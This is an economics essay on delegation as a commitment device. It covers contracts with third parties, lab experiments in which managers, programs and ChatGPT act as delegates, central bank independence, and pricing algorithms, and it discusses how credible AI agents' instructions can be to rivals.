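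Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract commits the firm to high output, which would make entry unprofitable. But if the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers may both gain by agreeing to lower output and sharing the savings. If they have the same information, they will renegotiate, and a competitor who foresees this will ignore the contract.

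Private information can stop a firm and its workers from renegotiating a contract meant to deter entry. Suppose that only the firm knows how weak demand is after a rival enters. The workers might accept a pay cut in return for lower output if demand has collapsed, but the firm would then claim a collapse in good times too. To prevent false claims, the workers may have to refuse some changes that would have benefited both sides. Output can then stay high after entry, so the contract can still deter the rival.

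Gerratana and Koçkesen find a similar obstacle when the principal can't see what the other side has done. In their bargaining game, accepting a low offer is worth 1 to the responder's side and accepting a high offer is worth 2. The responder's agent keeps whatever the deal yields, but he owes his principal 2 if he accepts the offer and 0.5 if he rejects it. Rejecting any offer therefore loses him 0.5. He would lose 1 by accepting a low offer, so he rejects it, but he breaks even by accepting a high offer, so he accepts. A proposer who expects this makes the high offer.

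If a low offer arrives anyway, the agent and the principal would both do better if he accepted it and paid her 1.2. He would lose 0.2 instead of 0.5, and she would get 1.2 instead of 0.5. If she could see the offer, she would agree to this, and the threat to reject low offers would collapse. But she cannot see it, and an agent with a high offer could claim it was low, pay her 1.2 and keep 0.8 for himself. She therefore refuses anything below 2, which is more than the agent will pay on a low offer, so he rejects the offer as the contract intended.

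This doesn't always work. In another of their games, both sides want to make matching choices, but each prefers a different match. To commit, the principal would have to charge her agent 2 for choosing her favourite and at least 3 for choosing the other side's. If the other side moves first and picks its own favourite, the agent can offer to pay her a flat 2.5 instead, whichever choice he makes. She gains by accepting whatever the other side has done, so the agent doesn't have to prove what it did, and the commitment fails.

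Gerratana and Koçkesen describe two other cases in which a contract may still bind. In a model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), the principal publishes a contract that she and the agent can secretly revise, and the agent later learns something that affects his payoff and may quit. Whether the published contract has any effect depends partly on whether the players' choices are strategic substitutes or complements. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) show that a contract can also remain binding if the principal and the agent can't transfer benefits to each other, since one of them may then be unable to compensate the other for agreeing to a change.

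### What can a rival know about an AI delegate?

An AI agent's instructions are often in a prompt, which its owner can write in private and replace in seconds. A firm can show a rival a prompt with instructions to pursue volume, and then run a different one. If the agent sets output every day, the rival should treat the prompt as the copper company treated the announced bonus.

Katz's exception may apply to some AI agents. A firm might use a standard agent with its default settings because adapting it would cost more than the firm could gain from secret changes. Rivals could then learn a lot by buying the same product and testing it. Forward induction is less promising because it depends on the agent being a costly purchase that makes sense only as part of a plan. If an AI negotiator costs almost nothing and saves its owner an afternoon's work, rivals can infer very little about how tough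 it is from her decision to use it.

The effect of a silent update to a model depends on who makes it. If a provider changes the model for reasons unrelated to the owner's dealings with her rival, the update can work like noise, leaving the rival's information slightly out of date, much as in Huck and Müller's experiment. If the owner chooses the update, it can work like a secret contract, because she can wait to make it until the rival has held back.

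Renegotiation weakens commitment more when a firm delegates to software than when it delegates to people. Dewatripont's workers have to agree to a new contract, and their doubts about the firm's honesty can prevent a deal. A program's owner needs no such agreement and can simply edit the prompt. A firm that rents a model has somewhat less freedom, because only the provider can change the behaviour trained into the model, and the provider may refuse to do so for one customer. But that strengthens the commitment only if the behaviour that matters comes from the training rather than the prompt.

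Publishing the rules can restore some commitment if breaking them is costly. In the copper example, the owner gains 56.25 by secretly departing from her announced bonus. If outsiders catch one such departure in four, the penalty must exceed 225 to deter her. Publication would also affect customers. Public contracts helped copper buyers but raised petrol prices, so requiring firms to disclose their agents' instructions could hurt buyers in markets where firms compete on price.

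A rival can also watch what the agent does. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that models of security often treat the defender as committed because an attacker can observe her repeatedly and learn how often she takes each action. He then considers attackers who can observe only some aspects of what she does. A deterrent is also only partly observable. A rival may learn over years how an automated system handles routine events, but if the threat works, nobody sees how the system responds to an attack.

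Outside attestation could give a rival evidence about the system itself. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded. An outsider can compare that statement with a fingerprint of the model and its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so an owner who modified the program after an inspection would be exposed. The rival still needs to know that the copy on that processor makes the real decision, and that the inspected instructions would produce the promised behaviour. Including the signed statement free with every offer would also help, because a confident rival has little incentive to pay for an inspection.

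Even then, the statement describes only what is running now. To rule out a change tomorrow, the owner would have to give someone else control over updates or accept a delay before any update took effect. A public notice period of 30 days would bind an AI negotiator roughly as the absent board of directors bound Schelling's house buyer, provided that the negotiation ended within the 30 days.

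## What happens when people in experiments delegate to agents and programs?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can guarantee the two conditions for commitment, that everyone sees the delegate's contract and that nobody can secretly change it. If strategic delegation still fails, there must be another reason. The best-known market experiment suggests that many opponents won't back down when they face a tougher delegate, even when backing down would earn them more.

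### The sales bonus in the laboratory

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the theory of sales bonuses on 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They used the same demand as in the copper example. Each firm had one student as its owner and another as its manager. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owner chose whether to pay the manager for profit alone or to add a bonus of 12 per unit. Both owners and both managers then learned which contracts were in force, and each manager chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

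In theory, every owner should add the bonus. If only one does, her manager produces 28 units, the rival's manager cuts back to 16, and she earns 448 instead of 400. If only her rival adds the bonus, she earns 256 instead of the 288 she would earn by adding it too.

Huck and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment. In the first, the same two firms faced each other throughout. In the other two, each firm met a new rival every year. Managers set output four times a year in the first two versions and once a year in the third.

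| | Theory | Same rival, four decisions a year | New rivals, four decisions a year | New rivals, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of contracts with a bonus** | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| **Output with a bonus, when the rival has none** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Output without a bonus, when the rival has one** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

Owners chose the bonus in only 109 of 540 decisions. In the two versions with four decisions a year, they chose it less often as they gained practice, and in one of those versions no owner chose it in the last five years.

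The owners may have avoided the bonus because they were cooperating, since both earn more if neither pays it. But Huck and colleagues doubt that cooperation fully explains the result. They cite an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people with changing partners cooperated about 22% of the time, and less as they gained experience. The owners here avoided the bonus at least two thirds of the time, and that share mostly held steady or rose.

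The theory predicted that managers without a bonus would yield to a rival who had one, but they hardly did. If the manager with the bonus produces 24 units, the other manager earns his firm 320 by producing 20 units and 288 by producing 24. Matching the rival therefore costs his own firm 32 and the rival's firm 96. Huck and colleagues suggest that people dislike coming out behind, and that some will give up money to avoid it. Managers with a bonus were also less aggressive than predicted.

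As a result, adding the bonus lowered an owner's earnings. When firms kept the same rival, an owner who added the bonus while the other didn't earned 293 on average. Each firm would have earned about 420 at the outputs managers chose when neither had a bonus. In all three versions, an owner did better without the bonus whatever the other owner did, so the students who avoided it were responding to what they saw.

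A more obedient delegate wouldn't have solved this problem. An owner who replaced her manager with a program that always produced 28 units would earn more than 400 only if the rival produced fewer than about 17.7. The managers who faced a bonus produced between 20.6 and 23 units on average, and if they did the same against the program, its owner would earn at most about 320. Her commitment would be public and irreversible, but she would still earn less than 400 because the rival would rather take a loss than give way.

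### Kinder results for the theory

Later experiments have found more of what the theory predicts. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied competition between a private firm seeking profit and a public firm seeking to maximise welfare. When a robot played the manager, both kinds of owner rewarded sales about as much as the theory predicts. This is consistent with the Berlin results. An owner has good reason to reward sales if she can count on managers to respond to their contracts as the theory assumes, and a robot can be programmed to do that.

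Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both halves of the theory. With strategic substitutes, principals gave their agents competitive incentives, as predicted. With strategic complements, principals didn't give the predicted cooperative incentives, like those of the petrol station owners who penalised sales. This matters because Fershtman and Judd had suspected that their theory was more relevant to price competition. Principals may have avoided cooperative incentives because a soft delegate helps the rival more than the principal, as in the petrol example, and a principal who compares herself with her rival may not want that.

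In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), owners could also choose whether to tie a manager's pay to revenue or to the firm's performance relative to its rival. They clearly preferred relative performance, as the theory predicts, and the published version, *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (2016), reports the same preference. But the 2008 version found that managers' output did not respond to the contract's type or terms. It concluded that owners were settling on an outcome that was better for both firms, rather than using the contract as a commitment. Relative-performance contracts also left both copper owners better off than sales bonuses did, so owners could have preferred them for that reason alone, without trying to influence the rival.

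### Delegates in bargaining

A delegate can help a negotiator without serving as a commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they chose to delegate or were required to.

Commitment can't explain this result, because a proposer's offer is already final. The responder is the player who needs commitment, to make a threat to refuse credible. Something about the delegate must have made responders more willing to accept low offers. In Huck and colleagues' account of the experiment, a responder may hesitate to punish the proposer because rejecting the offer would also hurt the delegate. The responder may also blame the proposer less for an offer that someone else made.

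These two explanations make different predictions about machines. If responders accept low offers to spare the delegate a loss, a proposer who replaces the delegate with software should lose this advantage, because a program loses nothing when a responder rejects its offer. If responders accept because they blame the proposer less, the proposer may keep the advantage, provided that people are willing to blame software.

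Delegates can also make bargaining worse for everyone. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory are extremely efficient, meaning that they rarely waste a gain both could have shared, yet real negotiations often break down. They attribute the difference to agents, who usually do the bargaining outside the laboratory. When they had agents bargain in the laboratory, inefficiency rose substantially.

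The economists Chlass and Miettinen note that, in commitment theory, bargaining should be efficient when everyone knows what each side would lose by backing down, and commitment should typically affect only who gets what. A principal should therefore weigh the agents' extra waste against any larger share she hopes to win. This waste also suggests that negotiating through others may carry risks besides incompatible commitments, since deals can fail even if neither side has deliberately committed itself.

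Human agents may also weaken a limit by treating it as a suggestion. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, some proposers set an upper or lower limit on what an intermediary could offer, while others gave the intermediary a non-binding suggestion of what to offer. Once the analysis accounted for the offers that the limits ruled out, intermediaries treated a limit much like a suggestion. An agent may therefore take a limit that the principal meant as a last resort as a hint about where to aim. If she wants the agent to start well away from the limit, she has to say so. The same problem could arise with an AI negotiator that works from written instructions, although ordinary software can enforce a limit without treating it as a hint.

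### A pricing program among human rivals

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) put a program into a market with people and measured who gained. The 309 participants played in markets of three firms, and each firm chose a high or low price in each round. Each firm earned 800 points if all three chose the high price and 480 if all three chose the low price. If only one firm chose the low price, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing. If two firms chose the low price, they earned 720 each. A firm maximizing its profit in the current round would therefore always choose the low price.

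In some markets, a program set the price for one of the firms. It charged the high price in the first round and then followed a version of tit-for-tat. If both rivals had charged the high price in the previous round, it did too. If only one had, it charged the high price with a probability of one half, and if neither had, it charged the low price. Normann and Sternberg assigned the program to a participant, who collected its earnings but had no control over its prices. They didn't tell the other participants what rule it followed.

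Some participants knew whether they were facing a program, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance. Everyone played three games of at least 20 rounds, with a new draw of rivals for each game. By the third game, participants had had time to learn, and firms charged the high price this often in rounds 6 to 19:

| | Three people | Two people and a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants knew whether a program was present** | 27.7% | 38.1% |
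| **Participants knew only that there might be one** | 21.8% | 50.6% |

The program made a statistically significant difference when participants were unsure, but not when they knew. These percentages include the program's own choices, which were more cooperative than most people's. The four groups still rank in the same order over all three games if we count only people's choices.

The program raised prices without threatening a harsher punishment. Suppose each firm charges the high price until someone undercuts it, then the low price forever. With three such firms, undercutting isn't profitable if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. If the program replaces one of them, that chance has to be at least about 69%, because the program sometimes lets a firm profit from undercutting for another round. From the twentieth round on, the actual chance was 70%, so cooperation was only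 just worthwhile in either case.

The program instead offered a reliable start and a quick return to high prices. It always opened with the high price, while only about a third of people did so in the first game in the all-human markets where participants were unsure. After a round in which one rival had charged the high price and the other the low one, people charged the high price 26% of the time and the program 50%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes related experiments in which players who cooperated no matter what kept cooperation going even among more selfish people.

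The program's owners earned significantly less than their rivals. If both rivals opened with the low price, each earned 720 in the first round and the program earned nothing. Copying them afterwards kept the program from falling further behind, but it never made up for that first round.

Normann and Sternberg conclude that each firm would like its rivals to adopt such a program first. Even if they are right, that isn't a reason for a firm to refuse to go first. An owner who wants profit should compare her earnings with what she would have earned without the program, not with what her rivals earn. The petrol station owner was right to delegate alone even though her rival gained much more. Average profits were higher in markets with a program (significantly so in the third game), so the program's owner may have gained too.

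Normann and Sternberg's experiment has a more serious limitation as a test of commitment. The owners didn't choose the program, and their rivals could learn its rule only by playing against it. Those rivals often failed to recognise it. At the end, participants who had been unsure whether their market included a program were paid to guess how likely it was. The average guess was 58% in markets without a program and 46% in markets with one. People seem to have associated cooperation with humans and failed attempts at it with machines. Rivals may therefore not recognise that an owner has committed herself by using a cooperative program unless she tells them. Telling them might not help, though, because the program had less effect when participants knew it was there.

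### Why writing the rule in advance might make people fairer

Someone who plays a game herself can decide one move at a time, but someone who programs a delegate has to decide beforehand what it will do in every situation it might meet. There are two reasons to think this would make her fairer.

First, someone who writes a program has to treat like cases alike, or at least notice when she doesn't. If she doesn't know which role her program will play in the ultimatum game, she has to choose both the offer it makes and the smallest offer it accepts. If she wants it to offer $2 out of $10 but refuse anything below $4, she can see the two numbers together. A person who plays one role at a time may never compare them.

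Second, she can't react in the heat of the moment. In a repeated game, one disappointing round can make a player angry enough to stop cooperating, and the others may then stop too. If she has already handed her moves to a program, she can't change them after a bad round or give in to the temptation to let others do the work near the end.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024) describes a model by Inês Terrucha and three colleagues that explores the second idea. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group has to contribute enough to a common fund over several rounds to avoid a disaster, but each member would like the others to pay. The model compares playing directly with delegating to an artificial agent. People who choose their own contributions sometimes make mistakes while playing. An agent carries out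 its strategy perfectly, but the person who delegated to it may have picked or programmed the wrong strategy.

In the model, groups that delegated avoided the disaster more often across a wide range of error rates, even though the wrong agent plays badly in every round and a slip during play directly affects only one. This could be because a slip changes how others behave. If some players contribute only as long as everyone else does, a single accidental missed payment can make them stop.

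Delegating groups succeeded more often but didn't always contribute more in total, so agents can help a group reach its target without making anyone more generous. In the model, when people could choose between ready-made agents and agents they had to program themselves, populations were more likely to settle on the ready-made ones. This may weaken the first reason to expect fairness, because someone who picks a ready-made agent never has to write down a whole strategy and so may never notice that she is asking for more than she would give.

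The model is also based on assumptions about how strategies spread, not on measurements of what people do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

The loss of anger is also hard to treat as a benefit because anger can deter rivals. In the Berlin market, managers who refused to yield protected their firms from rivals' sales bonuses. Their resistance cost them money in the year it happened, but it taught owners that an aggressive contract wouldn't pay. If those managers had been programs that simply maximised profit, they would have cut back to 16 units, and the bonus would have worked. A principal who delegates to such a program could therefore invite pressure that an angrier delegate would have deterred. She could program it to punish aggression, but this would deter rivals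 only if they knew about it.

### Delegating to avoid blame

People may delegate a decision to feel or look less responsible for it. This could explain why someone delegates even when doing so can't influence the other side.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), ran a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 and the recipient has to accept the result, so a commitment has no strategic value. Participants who divided the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% of participants chose to involve ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less than the others.

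People whom Tontrup and Sprigman classed as prosocial, and who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that the AI merely attracted selfish people without changing anyone's behaviour. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people had the most guilt to avoid. Participants who thought that the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

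To test whether people give less whenever a machine stands between them and the recipient, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control that replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program and kept the procedure the same. Paying through ChatGPT was slower, and the results support the idea that people treated it as something that could share the blame rather than as a faster or better way to pay.

This explanation also fits some of the evidence on human delegates. In other experiments, people who delegated a nasty decision were punished less, even when those affected understood why they had delegated. *Lying about Delegation* also describes the proposers who lied about having delegated as using the third party as a scapegoat.

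Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has delegated a decision to avoid blame or to commit itself. A company that says its software won't allow a discount may be describing a real limit, or it may be making a refusal easier to deliver. Either way, the customer hears that there is nobody to argue with. If the customer then walks away, a company that wanted an excuse can find a manager to make an exception, while one that wanted a commitment has to let the sale go.

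The evidence on blame also weakens the case that delegating to machines will make people fairer. A principal who writes an explicit rule has a record of what she asked for, but she can shift responsibility to an AI that seems to have some judgment of its own. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how she delegates. An experiment could separate them by comparing people who play for themselves, people who write a binding rule for their own moves, and people who write the same kind of rule for an AI agent to carry out. If planning ahead makes people fairer, those who bind themselves to a rule should act more fairly than those who play without one. If people delegate to shed blame, they should write more selfish rules for the AI than for themselves.

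## What does central bank independence show about binding a decision-maker?

Sales bonuses failed in the Berlin market because rival managers wouldn't give way. A government that hands monetary policy to an independent central bank doesn't need anyone to give way, but it does need firms and workers to believe that prices will rise slowly. They have reason to doubt this because the government may later want prices to rise faster.

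### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it won't protect them, but people know it will once the houses are there, so they build. This plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the government will want to abandon it when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

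The policymakers in this example want what their citizens want and aren't, in Kydland and Prescott's words, "stupid or evil". They fail because people can predict that they will always choose what is best at the time. The principal in the challenge game had the same weakness.

Inflation can create the same problem. Firms and workers agree on wages based on the price rises they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why even a government that acts for its citizens would want surprise inflation. Income taxes and unemployment benefits may lead people to work less than would be best for society. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. They estimate that an extra 1% of surprise inflation in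 1981 would have reduced the real value of American public debt by about $10 billion.

A small model shows the result. Let output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, equal surprise inflation plus a shock *s*, such as a jump in oil prices:

output = (inflation − expected inflation) + *s*

The government wants zero inflation and output of *k*, which is above normal. It tries to minimise this loss:

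½ × [*a* × inflation² + (output − *k*)²]

A government with a larger *a* cares more about inflation. It sees the shock before it chooses inflation, but people have to set wages before they see it. Once they have done so, the government's best choice is

inflation = (expected inflation + *k* − *s*) / (1 + *a*)

People can work this out too. The shocks average zero, so the only expectation that proves right on average is *k*/*a*. Inflation is then

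inflation = *k*/*a* − *s*/(1 + *a*)

Average inflation is *k*/*a*, but average output is no higher than normal, because people expected the inflation and set their wages accordingly.

Suppose *k* is 2, *a* is 0.5, and each year brings a shock of plus or minus 3 with equal probability. Inflation then averages 4%. In a bad year, the government raises inflation to 6%, so output falls by 1% instead of 3%. The government would like to keep this useful response to bad years while getting rid of the 4% average, which achieves nothing.

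### Three ways to bind the bank

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker breaks one. They suggest that Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years. The delay would remove the temptation, because people would have time to adjust their wages to any change.

A rule of zero inflation removes the 4% average inflation but stops the government from responding to shocks, so output falls by the full 3% in a bad year. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), simple rules can make output fluctuate so much that discretion is better. In the example, the rule is better than discretion when the shocks are 3 points, but if they were 4 points, the average loss would be 10 under the rule and about 8.7 under discretion.

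Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes appointing what economists call a conservative central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than society does. This is Schelling's agent with different goals. If the banker's *a* is 2, average inflation falls from 4% to 1%. But in a bad year he raises inflation by only 1 point, compared with the government's 2, and output falls by 2%.

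Rogoff shows that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so society shouldn't choose the most conservative banker it can find. In the example, the ideal banker's *a* would be about 1.5.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposes changing the banker's pay instead. If the banker shares society's preferences but faces a penalty of 2 for each percentage point of inflation, measured in the same units as the loss, every extra point becomes less attractive by the same amount, whatever the shock. The penalty therefore lowers average inflation to zero but leaves the banker's response to shocks unchanged.

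The table compares these arrangements when the shocks are 3 points, using society's own *a* of 0.5 to calculate the loss.

| | Average inflation | Inflation in a bad year | Output in a bad year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | 4% | 6% | −1% | 7.5 |
| **Fixed rule of zero inflation** | 0% | 0% | −3% | 6.5 |
| **Conservative banker (*a* = 2)** | 1% | 2% | −2% | 4.5 |
| **Performance contract** | 0% | 2% | −1% | 3.5 |

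The contract works best, and a government can get the same result with an inflation target. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson shows that this target should equal the best inflation rate minus the expected bias. In the example, the government tells the bank to aim for −4%, knowing that it will overshoot by 4 points on average.

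But the contract's advantage depends on what people know when they set wages. In *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider wage-setters who have some information about the shock in advance. In the example, if everyone foresees a 1-point fall in output, they expect the bank to respond, and inflation rises by 2 points without helping output. A fixed penalty can't prevent this because the problem changes from year to year and the penalty doesn't adjust. A banker with an *a* of 2 would cut the extra inflation to half a point. Herrendorf and Lockwood conclude that a conservative banker can be worth having even when the government can also use contracts and targets.

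Governments have rarely written contracts like this. According to *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh, 1995), New Zealand's system came closest, with clear procedures for setting targets and holding the bank to account, but nothing had really tested it yet. European reformers concentrated on protecting central banks from politicians and paid less attention to the bankers' incentives.

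The model also assumes that everyone knows how the economy works, which is when a rule looks best. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalls that Milton Friedman wanted the American constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Friedman didn't foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money very unstable, so Rogoff thinks adopting the rule would have been a mistake. The bank may also know things about the economy that the public doesn't, and in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe study how much discretion society should leave it in that case.

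### Letting the government overrule the bank, at a price

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann suggested a way to recover some flexibility. The government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the right to overrule him if it accepts a known penalty, such as a public row or a difficult vote in parliament.

Suppose people expect 1% inflation and a shock of −3 arrives. The banker from the table would choose 2% inflation, and the government would prefer 4%. Overruling him would reduce society's loss by 3. If the shock were −6, he would choose 3%, the government would prefer 6%, and overruling him would reduce the loss by 6.75.

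If the government would lose 5 by overruling the central banker, it will leave him alone after the smaller shock. After the larger one, he can avoid being overruled by raising inflation to about 3.4%, because the government would then gain no more than 5 by stepping in. So the government never has to overrule him. As long as such large shocks are rare, people will still expect inflation close to 1%.

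Overruling the banker has to be hard for the government, but not too hard. If the government could do it with no difficulty, the banker would have to do what it wanted every year, and average inflation would return to 4%. If the government couldn't do it at all, the banker would do too little in a crisis. Rogoff now thinks that central banks need some kind of escape clause, and that the 2008 recession was deeper and longer because they were slow to use one.

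### Who stops the government from changing its mind?

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum objects that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation. The government, which wanted surprise inflation in the first place, has to enforce the contract.

The example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the performance contract has persuaded people to expect zero inflation, and there is no shock this year. The government would now like inflation of about 1.3%, which would reduce its loss from 2 to about 0.7. It can get this by telling the banker it will waive the penalty. People who foresee this won't believe in the contract, just as the seller in Schelling's example won't believe in a bet the buyer can cancel.

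McCallum also denies that a bank without a binding commitment has to create too much inflation. It could respond to bad years exactly as the government would and still aim for zero inflation on average. He repeats both arguments in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*. Nothing in the economy prevents a bank from following this policy, but it would need a reason to turn down a gain every year.

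Barro and Gordon show that concern for its reputation can lead a government to keep its promise about inflation. In their model, if the government creates more inflation than it promised, people expect the high discretionary rate the following year. In the example without shocks, the government gains about 1.3 by breaking its promise, but its loss the next year rises from 2 to 6. It therefore keeps its promise if it cares at least a third as much about next year as about this year. Reputation is less effective in Barro and Gordon's own version, where the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation equals the loss a year later. A government that cares even slightly less about next year than about this year will break that promise. It can only keep a promise of some inflation, at a rate between zero and the discretionary rate.

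Concern for reputation could make delegation unnecessary, but a government that faces an election in three months may care very little about next year. A central banker with a long term will still be in office to deal with the consequences, so giving the banker the decision can help even if it doesn't remove the temptation.

The other reply is that taking power back is hard. Rogoff says that referees made much the same objection to his 1985 paper, calling an independent bank a "superficial veil" that a government could remove whenever it liked. He replies that independence creates useful frictions and barriers to interference. Surprise inflation works only if it arrives before people adjust their wages. A government that needs a year to change the law or replace the banker will usually have lost the surprise by then.

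McCallum is right that somebody can always undo the arrangement. But Lohmann's scheme shows that a commitment can work without being absolute if the government would lose more than it gained by undoing it. That could be true in most years but not in a crisis.

### What happened when countries tried it

In the best-known early study, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. The Academy cites this study among several that support the theory. The results only partly fit Rogoff's model, which predicts that a conservative banker will let output fluctuate more. Alesina and Summers found no sign of that.

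Critics doubted that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that financial firms bring about both low inflation and an independent central bank where they strongly oppose inflation. Campillo and Miron later found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade.

Rogoff finds the timing more persuasive. In 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40%. By April 2019, the International Monetary Fund was forecasting an average of 1.6% for advanced economies. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped lower inflation, but he thinks central bank independence mattered most by far, judging by when each country brought its inflation down. This timing is better evidence than a comparison of averages, but a country may grant its bank independence when voters have lost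 patience with inflation, and those voters might have forced inflation down even without an independent bank.

*Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* argues that the theory behind central bank independence rests on an implausible view of monetary policy and ignores the risks of giving central bankers so much discretion. Central bankers can make mistakes or pursue aims that voters don't share, and the barriers that prevent political interference also make it harder for politicians to correct them.

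Argentina tried a much stricter commitment. From 1991, a law fixed the peso at one dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves to back the pesos it issued, an arrangement called a currency board. Inflation, which had been above 2,000% in 1990, fell to single figures within a few years. But when a long recession began in 1998, the government couldn't let the peso fall to make exports cheaper. Depositors began withdrawing their money from the banks, and in December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals. Later that month it fell amid riots, and its replacement defaulted on the public debt. Argentina abandoned the fixed rate in January 2002, and the peso soon lost more than two thirds of its value.

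*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) pointed out that policymakers lose more by breaking a stronger commitment, and that this is a key reason they hesitate to make one. Even a large penalty may not make a commitment last. In the example, breaking the zero-inflation rule is worth about 8 to the government after a shock of −3, but about 33 after a shock of −8. A penalty of 20 would hold the government to the rule after the first shock, but after the second it would break the rule and incur the penalty as well.

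In the United States, the government has challenged a less rigid arrangement. The law allows the president to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, only for cause. In August 2025, President Trump said he was dismissing Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She sued, and was still in office when the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. That month the chair, Jerome Powell, revealed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the bank over interest rates. Trump also chose Kevin Warsh to replace Powell, whose term as chair was due to end in May 2026.

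These disputes support both McCallum and Rogoff. A president who wanted lower interest rates went after the people who set them, as McCallum would expect. But the law slowed him down, and Cook was still voting on interest rates months after he tried to dismiss her. He could also influence the bank without breaking any rule, by waiting for a term to end and appointing someone he preferred, so a commitment that depends on a particular person lasts only as long as that person stays in the job.

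### How far the comparison with an algorithm goes

An owner who delegates decisions to software to resist her own temptations faces much the same choice between credibility and flexibility as a government that delegates to a central bank. A lender, for example, may always prefer to give a late borrower another month, and borrowers who know this will pay late. Software that enforces the deadline could solve this problem, but it would also enforce the deadline during a flood.

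Walsh's contract may be easier to apply to a machine than to a person. A government has to guess how much a candidate dislikes inflation and how he will respond to a penalty. A programmer can add a fixed penalty to the quantity a program minimises, and the program will still respond to changing conditions. But McCallum's objection is also stronger for a machine, because the program's owner can change the penalty without a new law or a vacancy.

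The success of independent central banks is poor evidence that delegating decisions to an AI system could make a rival back down. Wage-setters only try to predict inflation, and they have no reason to make the central bank's commitment fail. An army or a competing firm may gain by finding a way around a commitment, or by making one of its own first.

People also have far more chances to learn what a central bank will do than what an automated deterrent will do. A central bank publishes its decisions several times a year, and anyone can compare them with inflation. An automated deterrent that works leaves no comparable record, because it is never triggered.

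Independent central banks still rely on human judgement, because governments hand monetary policy from politicians to officials who can recognise a crisis that nobody planned for. A machine with fixed instructions is closer to Argentina's currency board. An AI system that can use judgement may be closer to a central banker, but its owner and her rival would have to predict what it would regard as an emergency. A central bank that misjudges an emergency can usually change course at its next meeting, whereas a state can't take back a retaliatory strike.

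## When does a pricing algorithm act as a commitment?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a firm's prices, often by a rule based on rivals' prices. It acts as a commitment if rivals adjust to the rule and the owner leaves it in place even when another price would earn more that day. In the petrol example, a station owner gained by hiring a manager who was slow to cut prices. A program can go further by charging a high price as long as the rival does and cutting it as soon as the rival cuts.

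### Speed and commitment

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) distinguishes two features that people often confuse. One is speed, which is how quickly the program responds to a rival's price relative to how long the rival must wait before changing that price again. If the program can update every 15 minutes and the rival every hour, the program's response is in force for three quarters of each hour.

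A pricing algorithm commits its owner for as long as the owner can't change it. Brown and MacKay measure this commitment as the chance that the owner still can't change the algorithm when the rival next sets a price, multiplied by the weight the owner puts on later profits. An owner who rewrites the algorithm about once a month is almost fully committed against a rival that sets prices daily, but hardly committed against one that sets them monthly.

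In their main example, two firms have no costs, and each sells

1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the other firm's price)

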